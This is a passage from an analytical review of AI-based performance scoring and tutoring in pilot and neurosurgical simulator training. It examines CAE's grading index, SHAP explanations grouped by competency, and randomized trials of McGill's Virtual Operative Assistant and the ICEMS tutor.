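Every example also had a grade from a set of rules, which experts had written from the manufacturer's procedures and regulators' guidance on how far a pilot may deviate. The rules and the instructor gave the same grade in 70 per cent of cases, while the instructor was more generous in 26 per cent and stricter in 4 per cent. Agreement rose from 63 per cent in late 2018 to 83 per cent in late 2020, and Delisle and colleagues do not explain why. Engineers may have improved the rules. Instructors may also have moved their own grades towards the automated ones if they could see them, in which case the rise would not be evidence of accuracy.

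The developers trained models on three versions of the correct answer: the instructor's grade, the rule-based grade, and a blend that gave each half the weight. Training on the rules gives a new programme something to start from before it has collected many instructors' grades. The final index is a weighted average of four models, each of which scores the manoeuvre from 0 to 100. A convolutional neural network, which detects patterns in data, has a weight of 0.4. A support vector machine and a set of decision trees have 0.25 each, and a simpler neural network has 0.1. If the four models gave 70, 58, 66 and 60, the index would be

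$$0.4 \times 70 + 0.25 \times 58 + 0.25 \times 66 + 0.1 \times 60 = 65$$

The software converts any index from 62.5 up to 87.5 into a grade of 3, so this pilot meets expectations. If the first model had given 63 instead of 70, the index would have been 62.2 and the grade 2. An instructor who sees only the grade cannot tell that the pilot was close to getting a 2.

CAE also tried to correct for strict and lenient instructors. If an instructor's average grade is 10 per cent above the average for all instructors, the software lowers each of that instructor's grades by 10 per cent before training the model. A grade of 3, normally worth 75 points, becomes 67.5. The correction assumes that all instructors teach equally able pilots, so it would wrongly raise the grades given by instructors who mainly teach remedial sessions.

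### How many weak performances the models find

The support vector machine matched the instructor's grade about 85 per cent of the time after learning from around 500 examples, compared with about 60 per cent for the rule-based approach. However, in a test sample for which Delisle and colleagues publish the counts, 638 of 891 performances had a grade of 3, so always assigning a 3 would have been right 72 per cent of the time.

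The counts below, calculated from the published rates, show how the simpler neural network performed on each grade in the same sample. The researchers trained it once on the original data and once on data rebalanced to give rare grades more influence.

| Instructor's grade | Performances | Matched, original data | Matched, rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 22 | 24 |
| 2 | 153 | 23 | 96 |
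| 3 | 638 | 602 | 194 |
| 4 | 73 | 1 | 27 |

Before rebalancing, the network found most failures but missed 130 of the 153 performances that passed with room for improvement (a grade of 2). Instructors could most use a second opinion on these performances. After rebalancing, the network found 96 of them, but about three in four of the 2s it gave went to pilots whom the instructor had graded differently. Its overall accuracy fell from 73 to 38 per cent. This network has the smallest weight in the index, so the final grades should be more accurate than its own. Even so, an instructor who receives a 2 from any such model needs to know how often its 2s are right, and she can't learn that from an explanation of the individual case.

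### What a CAE instructor might see

*Intelligent Adaptive Flight Training System* (Delisle, 2022), the doctoral thesis behind the project, describes storing the rule-based grade, the model's grade and the instructor's grade side by side. Displaying these grades together could be useful. If the rules give a 2 and a model trained on instructors gives a 3, the pilot probably went outside a written tolerance in a way that instructors usually accept. The instructor could then look up the tolerance and decide whether the deviation matters.

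Explanations taken from the models themselves would refer to flight parameters. Delisle and colleagues want to show instructors which parameters were important, but warn that many are highly correlated, such as altitude and airspeed during a landing. They argue that combining models will make the assessments easier to explain. This is doubtful, since instructors would have to understand four models instead of one, and Delisle and colleagues report no test with instructors. Software could calculate Shapley values for each model and average them with the same weights as the scores, if all four models used the same inputs.

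The software can also misjudge when an exercise begins or ends. Its estimates were within 6 seconds of the true time in about 95 per cent of cases, which Delisle and colleagues consider a small error for an 80-second exercise. But a pilot's first reaction to an engine failure takes only a few seconds, so if the software detects the start late, both the score and the explanation could omit that reaction. Delisle and colleagues also acknowledge that the data may not contain the root cause of a problem, such as the loss of situation awareness behind a late reaction.

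### Explanations in the wrong vocabulary

Feature attributions can be correct but still useless to an instructor. In *AI-augmented Human Performance Evaluation for Automated Training Decision Support*, Palladino, Duff and colleagues recorded four pilots in a helicopter simulator practising autorotation, a controlled descent after the rotor loses drive. An instructor rated each stage of 84 attempts as good, fair or poor, and the best model matched 80.5 per cent of the ratings for the first stage. The published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 41 attempts, in which case the best model matched the instructor's rating on one more attempt than the next-best models did.

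The software calculated 7,200 statistics for each attempt. For one good entry into autorotation, SHAP ranked "Feature 382" as the most influential. This was an autocorrelation of the position of the collective, the lever that changes the angle of all the main rotor blades together. Autocorrelation measures how closely a signal resembles itself a moment earlier. An instructor would talk about whether the pilot lowered the lever promptly and smoothly, but nobody had established that Feature 382 measured this.

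Another study in Delisle's thesis produced explanations that instructors could read but would struggle to use. He sorted trainees into four groups by their results on psychometric tests, trained a model to predict the groups, and used SHAP to describe them. One group's description includes the words "neurotic, unstable, vulnerable, angry, abnormal, non-trustworthy". SHAP explained why the model assigned trainees to that group, but not why any of them flew badly. Delisle suggests adapting instructors' briefings to a trainee's group. But that description names no flying skill that an instructor could teach, and reading it before a session might well lead her to grade the trainee more harshly.

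### Adding attributions up to competencies

One remedy is to assign each input to a competency and add up the contributions. If $G_k$ is the group of inputs assigned to competency $k$, and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of input $i$, the competency's total is

$$C_k = \sum_{i \in G_k} \phi_i$$

Suppose a model gives a trainee a 0.42 risk of failing the next check, while the cohort average is 0.20. Both figures are invented.

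| Competency | Inputs and their contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Workload management | Delay in returning to interrupted checklists +0.20; share of tasks delegated −0.06 | +0.14 |
| Situation awareness | Delay in noticing changes of automation mode +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Manual flying | Speed errors +0.03; heading errors +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Procedures | Checklist items omitted −0.03 | −0.03 |

The totals add up to 0.22, the difference between 0.42 and 0.20. An instructor can read the right-hand column in a few seconds, and workload management is the obvious place to start.

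But the +0.14 could easily lead her to plan the wrong exercise. Workload management covers delegation as well as interruptions, and this trainee delegates better than average. Slow recovery from interruptions raised the estimate. If delegation had contributed −0.20, it would have cancelled out the contribution from interruptions, and workload management would have disappeared from the chart despite containing the largest problem. A chart should therefore show the increases and decreases within each competency separately and name the largest input to each.

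Correlated inputs cause trouble mainly when they belong to different competencies. If speed errors and heading errors tend to occur together, the method may divide the credit between them arbitrarily, but adding up the credit within the competency still gives manual flying +0.05. If pilots who return late to checklists also tend to fly less accurately, however, manual flying could receive part of the credit even if the model ignored it, as lifting did in the removals company example. The instructor might then schedule flying practice for a trainee whose difficulty is handling interruptions.

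An input may be evidence of two competencies, as the timing of the crossfeed valve was in Boeing's study. A trainee may return late to a checklist because she has too much to do, or because she has lost track of where she was. If the developer divides that +0.20 equally between workload management and situation awareness, their totals become +0.04 and +0.16, which makes situation awareness the main concern even though neither the trainee nor the model has changed. Counting the whole +0.20 under both would make the four totals add up to 0.42 instead of 0.22. Because 0.42 happens to equal the trainee's risk, the instructor might even take the mistake as confirmation that the totals are right. Instructors can mark a pilot down in two competencies for one event because grades do not have to add up to a fixed total, as attributions do. It would be safer to show the shared input on its own line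 and let the instructor ask the trainee what happened.

A competency can also look more important simply because engineers measured it in more ways. For example, a model might add 0.12 to the risk only when a trainee returns late to checklists, fails to delegate and misses a mode change. If the baseline is a trainee who does none of these, each input gets a Shapley value of 0.04. The first two inputs belong to workload management, which therefore gets 0.08, while situation awareness gets 0.04. If the software instead treated each competency as a single input when calculating Shapley values, both would get 0.06.

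Changing the comparison group can reverse the sign of a contribution. Suppose trainees who went on to pass had an average risk of 0.12. Relative to that average, this trainee's contributions might be +0.17 for workload management, +0.07 for situation awareness, +0.05 for manual flying and +0.01 for procedures, a total of 0.30. The contribution for procedures is positive here because the trainee omits slightly more checklist items than those who passed, but it was negative against the whole cohort because the trainee omits fewer than average. An instructor who saw "Procedures −0.03" could wrongly conclude that no further practice was needed.

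Many models add up evidence in log-odds, a scale on which equal steps do not produce equal changes in probability. Adding 0.5 raises a probability of 0.20 by 9 percentage points, to 0.29, but raises a probability of 0.42 by 12 points, to 0.54. Palladino and colleagues converted their SHAP values to probabilities for display. A developer who does the same should explain the conversion, because an input's contribution in percentage points can depend on the order in which the software adds the inputs.

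### Choosing between the approaches

Boeing's approach is better for a dispute about a particular moment. It can show what the pilot should have done, what the pilot did and which behaviour was missing. It cannot recognize good or bad performance that no author anticipated. It also does not combine behaviours into a grade, so the instructor still has to judge how serious the lapse was.

CAE's index can suggest how instructors would probably grade a manoeuvre, even where the written rules are too strict. This could help an airline find inconsistent grading across thousands of sessions. The index is much less useful to an instructor planning the next lesson, because it grades the manoeuvre as a whole and its inputs are not competencies. Adding up the attributions by competency would give an explanation in terms of competencies, but someone must first decide which inputs belong to which competency,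 as in Boeing's paper. The result would describe what moved the estimate, but it would not show that practising workload management would lower the trainee's risk by 14 percentage points.

A brief search found no pilot-scoring studies from 2025 or 2026 that had tested explanations on instructors. *Assessing and Visualizing Pilot Performance in Traffic Patterns* (2025) combines metrics from simulator flights by 30 general aviation pilots into a composite score with a visual display. In Halldale's *ADDIE IT, AI, CBTA Integration*, an industry speaker says that companies are still identifying which measurements, such as eye tracking, could support an instructor's observations. For now, an airline that buys an automated scoring system would have to find out for itself whether the explanations help its instructors grade more accurately or choose better exercises.

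## The Virtual Operative Assistant: a transparent score and its side effects

A research group at McGill University built the Virtual Operative Assistant, a program that scores simulated brain surgery and shows trainees what to practise next. Its score is a sum of four metrics, so an instructor can check it with a calculator, which is not possible with CAE's index. The group also tested the program in a randomized trial and later examined what happened to skills it did not teach.

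### Four metrics out of 270

In the simulated operation, the trainee tries to remove a whole tumour near the surface of the brain with as little bleeding and damage to healthy tissue as possible. The dominant hand holds an ultrasonic aspirator, which removes tissue. The other hand holds bipolar forceps, which can hold tissue aside or seal a bleeding vessel.

Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues (2020), in *The Virtual Operative Assistant*, used recordings of 50 people performing this operation. They classed 28 as skilled (14 staff neurosurgeons, 4 fellows and 10 senior residents) and 22 as novices (10 junior residents and 12 medical students). They computed 270 metrics from the simulator's data, then added and removed metrics in turn to find the four that best separated the two groups.

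The software standardizes each metric by subtracting the average of the 50 participants and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely they varied. A value of 1.0 means one standard deviation above average. A classifier called a linear support vector machine then multiplies each standardized value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It labels the performance "skilled" if the total is positive and "novice" if it is negative.

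| Metric | Group | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum force applied with the bipolar forceps | Safety | −0.6002 |
| Rate of bleeding | Safety | −0.5106 |
| Average distance between the tips of the two instruments | Movement | −1.4902 |
| Average acceleration of the bipolar forceps | Movement | −0.2710 |

All four weights are negative, so a lower value always raises the score.

Mirchi and colleagues tested the classifier by training it on 49 of the 50 participants, using it to classify the one left out, and repeating this for each participant. It classified 46 correctly (92 per cent), whereas labelling everyone skilled would have been right 56 per cent of the time. All four errors were novices classified as skilled, which is the more worrying mistake in a program used to decide when a trainee can move on. The 92 per cent is probably too high if the researchers chose the metrics using all 50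 people, because each person left out would already have influenced that choice.

The study labelled participants "skilled" or "novice" by career stage, regardless of how well they operated, so a senior resident who had a bad day still counted as skilled. The groups also differed in other ways. Men made up 27 of the 28 skilled participants but only 14 of the 22 novices, and a classifier can use any difference that affects the metrics, whatever its cause.

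### An exact explanation of one score

The group's patent application, Mirchi, Ledwos and colleagues (2022), in *Method and System for Generating a Training Platform*, writes the score as a sum. For four metrics it is

$$h(x) = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \theta_3 x_3 + \theta_4 x_4$$

where each $x_i$ is a standardized metric, each $\theta_i$ is its weight, and $\theta_0$ is the intercept, a constant that moves the boundary between the two labels. The average of a standardized metric is zero, so by Lundberg and Lee's rule each metric contributes its weight multiplied by its standardized value. Unlike a LIME explanation, this involves no approximation, because it is the calculation that produced the score. The comparison group is the original 50 participants.

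Suppose a trainee presses hard with the forceps and causes more bleeding than average, but keeps the two instruments close together. Her values are invented.

| Metric | Standardized value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar force | 1.0 | −0.6002 | −0.60 |
| Bleeding rate | 0.5 | −0.5106 | −0.26 |
| Tip distance | −0.8 | −1.4902 | +1.19 |
| Bipolar acceleration | 0.2 | −0.2710 | −0.05 |
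| Total before the intercept | | | +0.28 |

If the intercept is zero, as the patent application allows, the program calls her skilled. The application also gives a formula for converting the total into a probability:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.28}} \approx 0.57$$

She would therefore see "57 per cent skilled". However, the published table of weights does not include the intercept, and the program leaves it out of the feedback on individual metrics. An intercept below −0.28 would make the same trainee a novice without changing any of her four contributions. Without the intercept, the display shows how the trainee differs from the average participant, but it cannot show whether she is classed as skilled or as a novice.

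The more serious problem is that she is worse than average on three of the four metrics, including both safety metrics, but her tip distance outweighs all three. The two safety weights add up to 1.11, compared with 1.49 for tip distance alone. A trainee with average acceleration who is one standard deviation worse than average on both force and bleeding, but one standard deviation better on tip distance, therefore scores +0.38.

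Mirchi and colleagues acknowledge that a very good result on one metric can overcompensate for poor results on others, and argue that the feedback on individual metrics lets users notice this. That feedback is an advantage over a bare label, because an instructor who saw only "57 per cent skilled" would have no reason to look at the trainee's use of force, whereas the list of contributions directs her to it.

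### Why the teaching order differs from the model's ranking

The program teaches the metrics in two steps. The first covers the safety metrics, force and bleeding, and the second covers tip distance and acceleration. Tip distance has the largest weight, but safety comes first because the experienced neurosurgeons the developers consulted considered it more important. A trainee has to reach the required level on both safety metrics before she can start the second step.

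Under this rule, the trainee in the example has to repeat the operation even though her total score is positive, because her force and bleeding are both above average and the program marks them red. Surgeons added the rule separately because they knew that a patient can survive widely spaced instruments more easily than uncontrolled bleeding, and the classifier's weights do not reflect that.

The pass mark is rather lenient. The boundary between red and green is the average of all 50 participants, 22 of whom were novices. A trainee can therefore get green for force while pressing harder than a typical neurosurgeon. An instructor might reasonably but wrongly assume that green means "as good as a surgeon".

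The grouping also shows one way to turn metrics into competencies. In the patent application, Mirchi and colleagues suggest that developers could group metrics by the skill they measure, by the size of their weights, or by how hard they are to learn. Only the first option gives an instructor a competency she would recognize. Grouping by weight would show her what separates the two classes of participant, but it might combine skills she would never teach together.

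For each metric, the program adds spoken and written advice and a video of a skilled surgeon. These help because "reduce your maximum force" does not show a trainee how to hold the forceps. The maximum also comes from a single moment, and a trainee cannot tell from the number when it occurred. Mirchi and colleagues were developing a way to extract the part of the recording that led to a novice result, so that trainees could compare it with an expert's performance. An instructor would benefit at least as much, since she could check whether the force was careless or necessary.

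### The randomized trial

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 70 medical students without surgical experience to three groups. After each practice operation, 23 students received feedback from the tutor, 24 from a remote instructor, and 23 received none and used the time to reflect and set goals. The instructors were two senior neurosurgery residents who watched the operations on a screen and followed a debriefing script. They did not know which metrics the tutor used.

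Each student performed five practice operations of up to five minutes, then a longer and more realistic one. A separate neural network scored their performance from 16 metrics, giving an Expertise Score from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). Experts who didn't know which group each student belonged to also rated the realistic operation on a standard surgical scale with six categories, each scored from 1 to 7.

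| Outcome | Tutor compared with instructor | Tutor compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise Score, practice operations | +0.66 (0.55 to 0.77) | +0.65 (0.54 to 0.77) |
| Expertise Score, realistic operation | +0.53 (0.40 to 0.67) | +0.49 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| Global expert rating, realistic operation | +0.23 (−0.59 to 1.06) | +0.78 (−0.06 to 1.61) |

The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals. The tutor's advantage on the Expertise Score is large. Its students began at −0.57 and finished the practice operations at 0.14, while the other two groups' scores hardly changed. The tutor's students still did not reach the level of senior experts, which starts at 0.33.

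The experts' global ratings do not show a clear difference between the tutor's students and the instructors' students. Fazlollahi and colleagues call the ratings consistent with equivalent quality, but the confidence interval also includes a one-point advantage for the tutor and an advantage of more than half a point for the instructors. The experts rated the tutor's students significantly higher on respect for tissue, economy of movement and overall performance than students who received no feedback.

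The tutor taught four of the 16 metrics in the Expertise Score, while the instructors taught all six categories of the rating scale. Fazlollahi and colleagues acknowledge that either measure alone could favour one group. The overlap between teaching and scoring does not fully explain the tutor's advantage, because eight metrics that it did not teach also improved compared with the other groups.

The Expertise Score can miss improvement. The instructors' students received ratings 0.85 to 1.18 points higher than the group without feedback for respect for tissue, economy of movement and instrument handling. Yet their average Expertise Score was −0.60 before the practice operations and −0.62 at the end, so an instructor who relied on it would have concluded that her teaching had achieved nothing. Fazlollahi and colleagues accept that the algorithm failed to detect the students' improvement.

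The results on the tutor's own objectives were mixed. All 23 of its students passed the safety step, and 14 also completed the movement step. Force, tip distance and acceleration improved relative to both other groups. Bleeding rate, one of the two safety metrics, varied so much between students that the groups did not differ significantly on it.

The trial tested a complete teaching package. No group received the "skilled" or "novice" label without the reasons for it, so we cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the videos or the rule about repeating the safety step. The trial also did not compare the tutor with an experienced surgeon standing beside the trainee. The tutor saved about 53 hours of expert supervision, which might be reason enough to use it for early practice. But the students taught by instructors felt more relaxed, and 22 of the 23 who used the tutor would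 have preferred to learn from both the tutor and an instructor.

### What happened to the skills the tutor did not teach

A year later, the group looked beyond the four metrics. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) compares the 23 students who used the tutor with the 23 who received no feedback. The group judged the changes against the performance of 14 staff neurosurgeons, and the expert benchmark for each metric was the surgeons' average, plus or minus one standard deviation.

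The analysis covered 180 of the 270 metrics. It left out 90 that described the suctioning of blood, because the amount of bleeding varied too much. Between the first and fifth practice operations, 52 metrics outside the curriculum changed significantly in the tutor group but not in the group without feedback.

Some of the 52 changes may be flukes because Fazlollahi and colleagues did not adjust for the number of tests. About nine of the 180 metrics would appear to change by chance alone, though that is far fewer than 52. The differences below are more secure because they come from direct comparisons between the two groups after training, with p-values of 0.006 or less. The middle column shows each difference as a percentage of the surgeons' average so that the sizes can be compared.

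| Metric the tutor did not teach | Tutor group compared with no feedback | Tutor group compared with the expert benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of removing healthy tissue | Lower by 76% | Reached it |
| Maximum divergence of the instruments | Lower by 97% | Reached it |
| Speed of the dominant hand | Lower by 48% | Below it |
| Acceleration of the dominant hand | Lower by 35% | Below it |
| Rate of removing the tumour | Lower by 32% | Below it |

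The first two results show that the students damaged less healthy tissue and kept better control of both instruments, although the tutor gave no direct feedback on either metric. The other three show that they worked more slowly than both the surgeons and the students who had received no feedback.

Students who practised without feedback were removing both the tumour and healthy tissue faster by the fifth operation. The tutor's students reduced the damage to healthy tissue but did not get significantly faster at removing the tumour. The tutor therefore did not make them worse at removing tumours, though they missed an improvement that other students made simply by practising.

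An instructor might accept that exchange in a beginner, since a careful trainee can learn to speed up later, but would be less happy with it in a senior resident. The expert ratings from the trial are somewhat reassuring, because the raters gave the tutor's students higher marks for economy of movement than they gave students without feedback. But the raters watched the realistic sixth operation, while the metrics were analyzed for the fifth practice operation, so both findings may be accurate.

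The original trial assigned students at random, so the tutor probably caused the differences between the groups, but the reason for them is less certain. The students had watched videos of expert surgeons, which could explain why some untaught skills improved but not why others moved away from the expert level. Fazlollahi and colleagues note that all four taught metrics depended on the non-dominant hand, and suggest that the effort of controlling it may have changed how students moved the dominant hand. They also point to the form of the advice. A student told after every operation to use less force or acceleration may become gentler throughout, even when she needs to move firmly or quickly.

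The analysis did not include the group taught by instructors. Human teaching may also have side effects, and the comparison cannot show whether they would be smaller.

### Metrics that classify and metrics worth teaching

A metric is useful to a classifier if it differs between skilled people and novices and adds information the other metrics lack. It is worth teaching if improving it makes a trainee a better surgeon. Metrics often meet both conditions, but the search through 270 metrics tested only for the first.

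The search can even discard an important metric because it is closely related to one already on the list. If skilled surgeons both keep their instruments closer together and remove tumours faster, either metric would identify them, so a classifier needs only one. Dropping the removal rate would not make the classifier less accurate as long as the two metrics remained correlated, but they may stop being correlated once trainees deliberately practise keeping the instruments close. By the end of the course, the tutor's students had reached the expert benchmarks for the metrics it taught, yet they removed the tumour more slowly than the experts.

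None of the four metrics measures how much of the tumour the trainee removed, although that is the purpose of the operation. Someone who held the instruments still and close together without touching the brain would apply no force, cause no bleeding and have no acceleration, and so would look highly skilled on these metrics alone. Mirchi and colleagues foresaw this kind of problem when they asked whether such a platform makes trainees more skilled or shows them how to "cheat" the algorithm. The students in the trial simply followed the advice, which did not mention how fast to remove the tumour.

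The fixed negative weight on acceleration also means that lower acceleration always improves the score, even when the hand is already slower than an expert's. The weight reflects a difference between two groups, so a trainee who keeps reducing acceleration can end up moving unlike either group.

The explanation remains faithful throughout and trainees can act on it, but it cannot establish that doing so will help. The instructor needs to know this before she turns a list of contributions into a lesson plan.

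### Remedies

Fazlollahi and colleagues conclude that experts should weigh the gains and losses before a training programme adopts such a tutor. They propose designing the curriculum with the neurosurgical training programme and combining the tutor with expert teaching. McGill Reporter's *Assessing unintended consequences in AI-based neurosurgical training* goes further, saying that human instructors are still necessary to detect and compensate for unintended changes.

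An instructor can do this only if she sees more than the four taught metrics. The simulator already records the data for the others, so the program could alert her when a trainee moves outside the expert range on any of them. It would have to limit these alerts, because a list of 180 metrics would be no more usable than the 7,200 statistics in the helicopter study.

The program could also replace advice such as "move less" with a target range. The surgeons' average speed with the dominant hand was 13.5 millimetres per second, and one standard deviation either side gives a range of 11.5 to 15.5. A trainee working at 8 would see that she had slowed down too much. The instructor would still have to decide when to work on speed, because a beginner who hurries to match an expert may damage healthy tissue. Fazlollahi and colleagues suggest that the standard of a junior resident may be a more practical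 goal for medical students.

They also want to combine metrics into measures that surgeons already use, such as economy of movement. As with the competency totals for pilots, an instructor would still need to see which part of a combined measure was weak.

Their remaining proposal is to give feedback during the operation, so that a trainee learns to use less force when she is using too much. This should make the advice less likely to make her gentler everywhere. It would not help with skills the system does not measure, which is one reason to keep an instructor involved. Giglio, Fazlollahi and colleagues (2025) have since compared the group's real-time tutor alone with expert instruction that draws on the tutor.

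## Giving instructors the AI's error data

The McGill group's next tutor, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), gives feedback while the trainee is still operating. It runs on the same brain surgery simulator as the earlier post-exercise tutor and scores the trainee every 0.2 seconds, from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). The group first tested ICEMS as a replacement for an instructor. In a second trial, published in 2025, one instructor received the system's alerts and decided what to say about them.

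### How the system detects an error

*Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) describes ICEMS as six neural networks. One calculates the overall score, and the other five each monitor one metric: the risk of bleeding, the risk of injuring healthy tissue, the distance between the instrument tips, the force on the bipolar forceps, and the force on the aspirator. The researchers trained the system on recordings of neurosurgeons and medical students.

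The expert benchmark changes during the operation because the software uses the trainee's current actions to estimate what an expert would be doing at that moment. It reports an error when the trainee differs from this estimate by more than one standard deviation for more than one second. Suppose the estimate for aspirator force is 0.10 newtons and the standard deviation is 0.03 (both figures are invented). The software would report an error if the trainee pressed with 0.15 newtons for two seconds, but not for half a second.

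Each error has one fixed spoken instruction, except forceps force, which has one for too much and one for too little. If a trainee makes several errors at once, the software mentions only the most important. It ranks injury to healthy tissue first, then bleeding, tip distance, forceps force and aspirator force. A trainee who causes bleeding by pressing too hard with the aspirator may therefore hear about the bleeding but not the force.

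An instructor can't check the overall score with a calculator, as she could with the earlier tutor's score. The alerts don't explain the overall score either, because they come from separate networks and don't show how much an error lowered it. But they do show which metric went wrong and when, so an instructor who receives one can look at the trainee's hands straight away.

### When instructors could not see the data

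Yilmaz and colleagues compared ICEMS with in-person teaching in a randomized trial and analyzed data from 97 medical students. Of these, 33 heard the system's spoken instructions while operating and then watched ten-second clips of their errors. Another 32 learned from one of two senior neurosurgery residents, who could talk freely, debrief the student for five minutes and demonstrate techniques on the simulator. The remaining 32 received only their scores on the five metrics after each operation. The residents did not know which metrics ICEMS assessed.

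By the fifth practice operation, the AI group scored 0.33 higher overall than the residents' students (95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.49). On a longer, more realistic operation without feedback, these two groups averaged −0.23 and −0.26, and the three groups did not differ significantly.

Two experts who did not know which group each student was in also rated the realistic operation on a seven-point scale. Their overall ratings did not differ significantly between the AI group (4.30) and the residents' students (4.11), although the AI group was clearly better at controlling bleeding. These ratings deserve little weight, because the two experts' exact ratings agreed barely more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.02). Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that the software's score and the experts' ratings might be interchangeable because they are correlated, but the correlation was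 only 0.22, so a student's rank on one measure accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in rank on the other.

Students taught by the residents pressed harder with the forceps and had a higher risk of injuring healthy tissue than before any teaching. Yilmaz and colleagues offer several reasons: the residents could not see how much force a student was applying, they may have concentrated on the dominant hand, and they may have become tired. The first reason is the best argument for giving instructors the data, because even a more experienced instructor could not see force on a screen.

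### One set of alerts, three ways of delivering them

*Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 88 medical students to three groups and analyzed 87. The students were in the first years of their training at four Quebec medical schools. All three groups received feedback only when ICEMS detected an error.

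- In the AI voice group (30 students), the software spoke its own instructions.
- In the scripted group (29), coloured indicators alerted one of two residents, who read out the same words the software would have used.
- In the adapted group (28), the same indicators alerted a third resident, who chose what to say.

Each student completed six five-minute practice operations in a single session. The first was a baseline without feedback, the next four included feedback, and the sixth tested what the student could do unaided. ICEMS scored these six and the 13-minute realistic operation that followed, which also had no feedback.

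The table compares the adapted group with the other two. Brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Compared with AI voice | Compared with scripted instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, fifth practice operation | +0.26 (0.09 to 0.43) | No significant difference |
| Overall score, sixth practice operation | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Overall score, realistic operation | +0.20 (0.06 to 0.34) | +0.18 (0.03 to 0.32) |
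| Bleeding risk, realistic operation | Lower by 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) | No difference reported |
| Injury risk, realistic operation | Lower by 0.03 (0.01 to 0.04) | No difference reported |
| Frustration, fear and similar emotions after the session (7-point scale) | +0.42 (0.01 to 0.82) | No difference reported |
| Mental effort due to the difficulty of the material (5-point scale) | +0.56 (0.18 to 0.94) | No difference reported |

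The adapted group also had a lower bleeding risk than both other groups during practice, from the third operation to the sixth. But its average score on the realistic operation was −0.14, which is still on the novice side of the scale.

Giglio and colleagues had expected personal teaching to be less stressful and demanding, but found the opposite. They suggest that frustration may have helped the students learn, but the trial cannot test this. A demanding instructor could equally have caused both the frustration and the improvement.

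The lack of a difference at the sixth operation is hard to explain. Giglio and colleagues suggest that the students were tired, but the adapted group was ahead again on the realistic operation, which came afterwards and lasted more than twice as long. With fewer than 31 students in each group, chance could easily hide a real difference in one operation or exaggerate a small one in another. The adapted group's advantage over the scripted group on the realistic operation was also only just significant (p = 0.049).

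### The explanation, the alert or the teacher

The AI voice and the scripted residents gave the same alerts in the same words, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of having a person deliver the message. The scripted group scored 0.23 higher at the fifth practice operation (0.04 to 0.41), but the groups' averages on the realistic operation were almost equal (−0.32 and −0.35). Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman (2025) conclude that "delivery matters" in a commentary published with the trial, *Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*. They write that the scripted group was also ahead on the realistic operation, but Giglio and colleagues found no significant difference there. A human voice may help students during practice, but the trial provides little evidence that the benefit lasts.

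The difference between the scripted and adapted groups is more relevant to what an explanation adds. The software reported only that a metric was outside the expert range. The third resident could explain the error by pointing out what the student had just done and how to correct it. But the two groups also had different teachers. One resident taught all 28 students in the adapted group, so the trial cannot distinguish the effect of adapting the message from the effect of that resident's teaching. Recruiting more students would not help if the same resident taught them.

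The residents' expectations may also have affected the results, since all three are co-authors of the paper. Giglio and colleagues describe the instructors as blinded to group assignment, but a resident reading from a script must know he is doing so. The resident who could speak freely may have taught with more enthusiasm.

The trial cannot measure the effect of the alerts, since every group had them. Measuring it would require a fourth group, whose instructor spoke freely but saw no alerts. Without that group, the paper's claim that AI data improved human teaching remains untested, because an excellent teacher might have achieved the same result by watching the screen.

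The 2024 trial is a rough substitute. On the realistic operation, the instructors without data finished 0.03 behind the AI tutor, while the instructor with data finished about 0.20 ahead of it a few years later. This fits the idea that the alerts helped. However, the AI tutor of 2024 also showed students videos of their errors, and the instructors had time for demonstrations and debriefings, so both the AI tutoring and the human instruction differed between the two studies.

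A better design would have several instructors each teach half of their students with the indicators on and half with them off, so that differences between teachers would largely cancel out. Researchers could also record when an instructor disagreed with an alert. In the 2025 trial, the residents' task was to respond to alerts, and Giglio and colleagues do not report how many alerts were false or whether the third resident ignored any. The trial therefore provides no evidence about over-reliance.

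### The same system as prompter and judge

ICEMS determined when students received feedback and then scored the result. All three groups received feedback on the same five metrics, so this does not automatically favour the adapted group, but it does limit what a higher score means. An instructor who watches the indicators can learn which phrases turn them off, and students who score higher may not be operating better in ways the software does not measure. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that a trainee can handle the instruments correctly without removing enough of the tumour. The 2025 trial did not include ratings by independent surgeons. Recai Yilmaz, who worked on both trials, has a pending patent on the monitoring method.

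A follow-up analysis of the same 87 students, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance* (Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues, 2025), provides a partial check on the ICEMS scores. It used the simulator's own recordings of blood loss, removal of healthy tissue, tip distance and force. During practice, these measurements broadly supported the scores. Compared with the AI voice group, the adapted group removed less healthy tissue and caused less blood loss in some of the operations. It also used less force with the aspirator than both other groups.

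The two sets of results do not match on the realistic operation, which mattered most. ICEMS estimated lower risks of bleeding and injury for the adapted group than for the AI voice group, but showed no difference in aspirator force. The simulator recorded less aspirator force for the adapted group (0.08 newtons compared with 0.12), but no significant difference in blood loss or in the removal of healthy tissue. The measures differ because ICEMS estimates risk at each moment and compares force with a changing benchmark, while the simulator records what happened. But an instructor who reads "lower bleeding risk" will probably assume that the student caused less bleeding, and the simulator's recordings do not confirm that for this operation.

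Davidovic and colleagues analysed only measurements related to the instructions, so their analysis cannot show whether other skills changed. Lower aspirator force could slow tumour removal, a side effect already seen with the earlier tutor, but neither paper reports how much tumour the students removed.

### What the instructor's own words may have added

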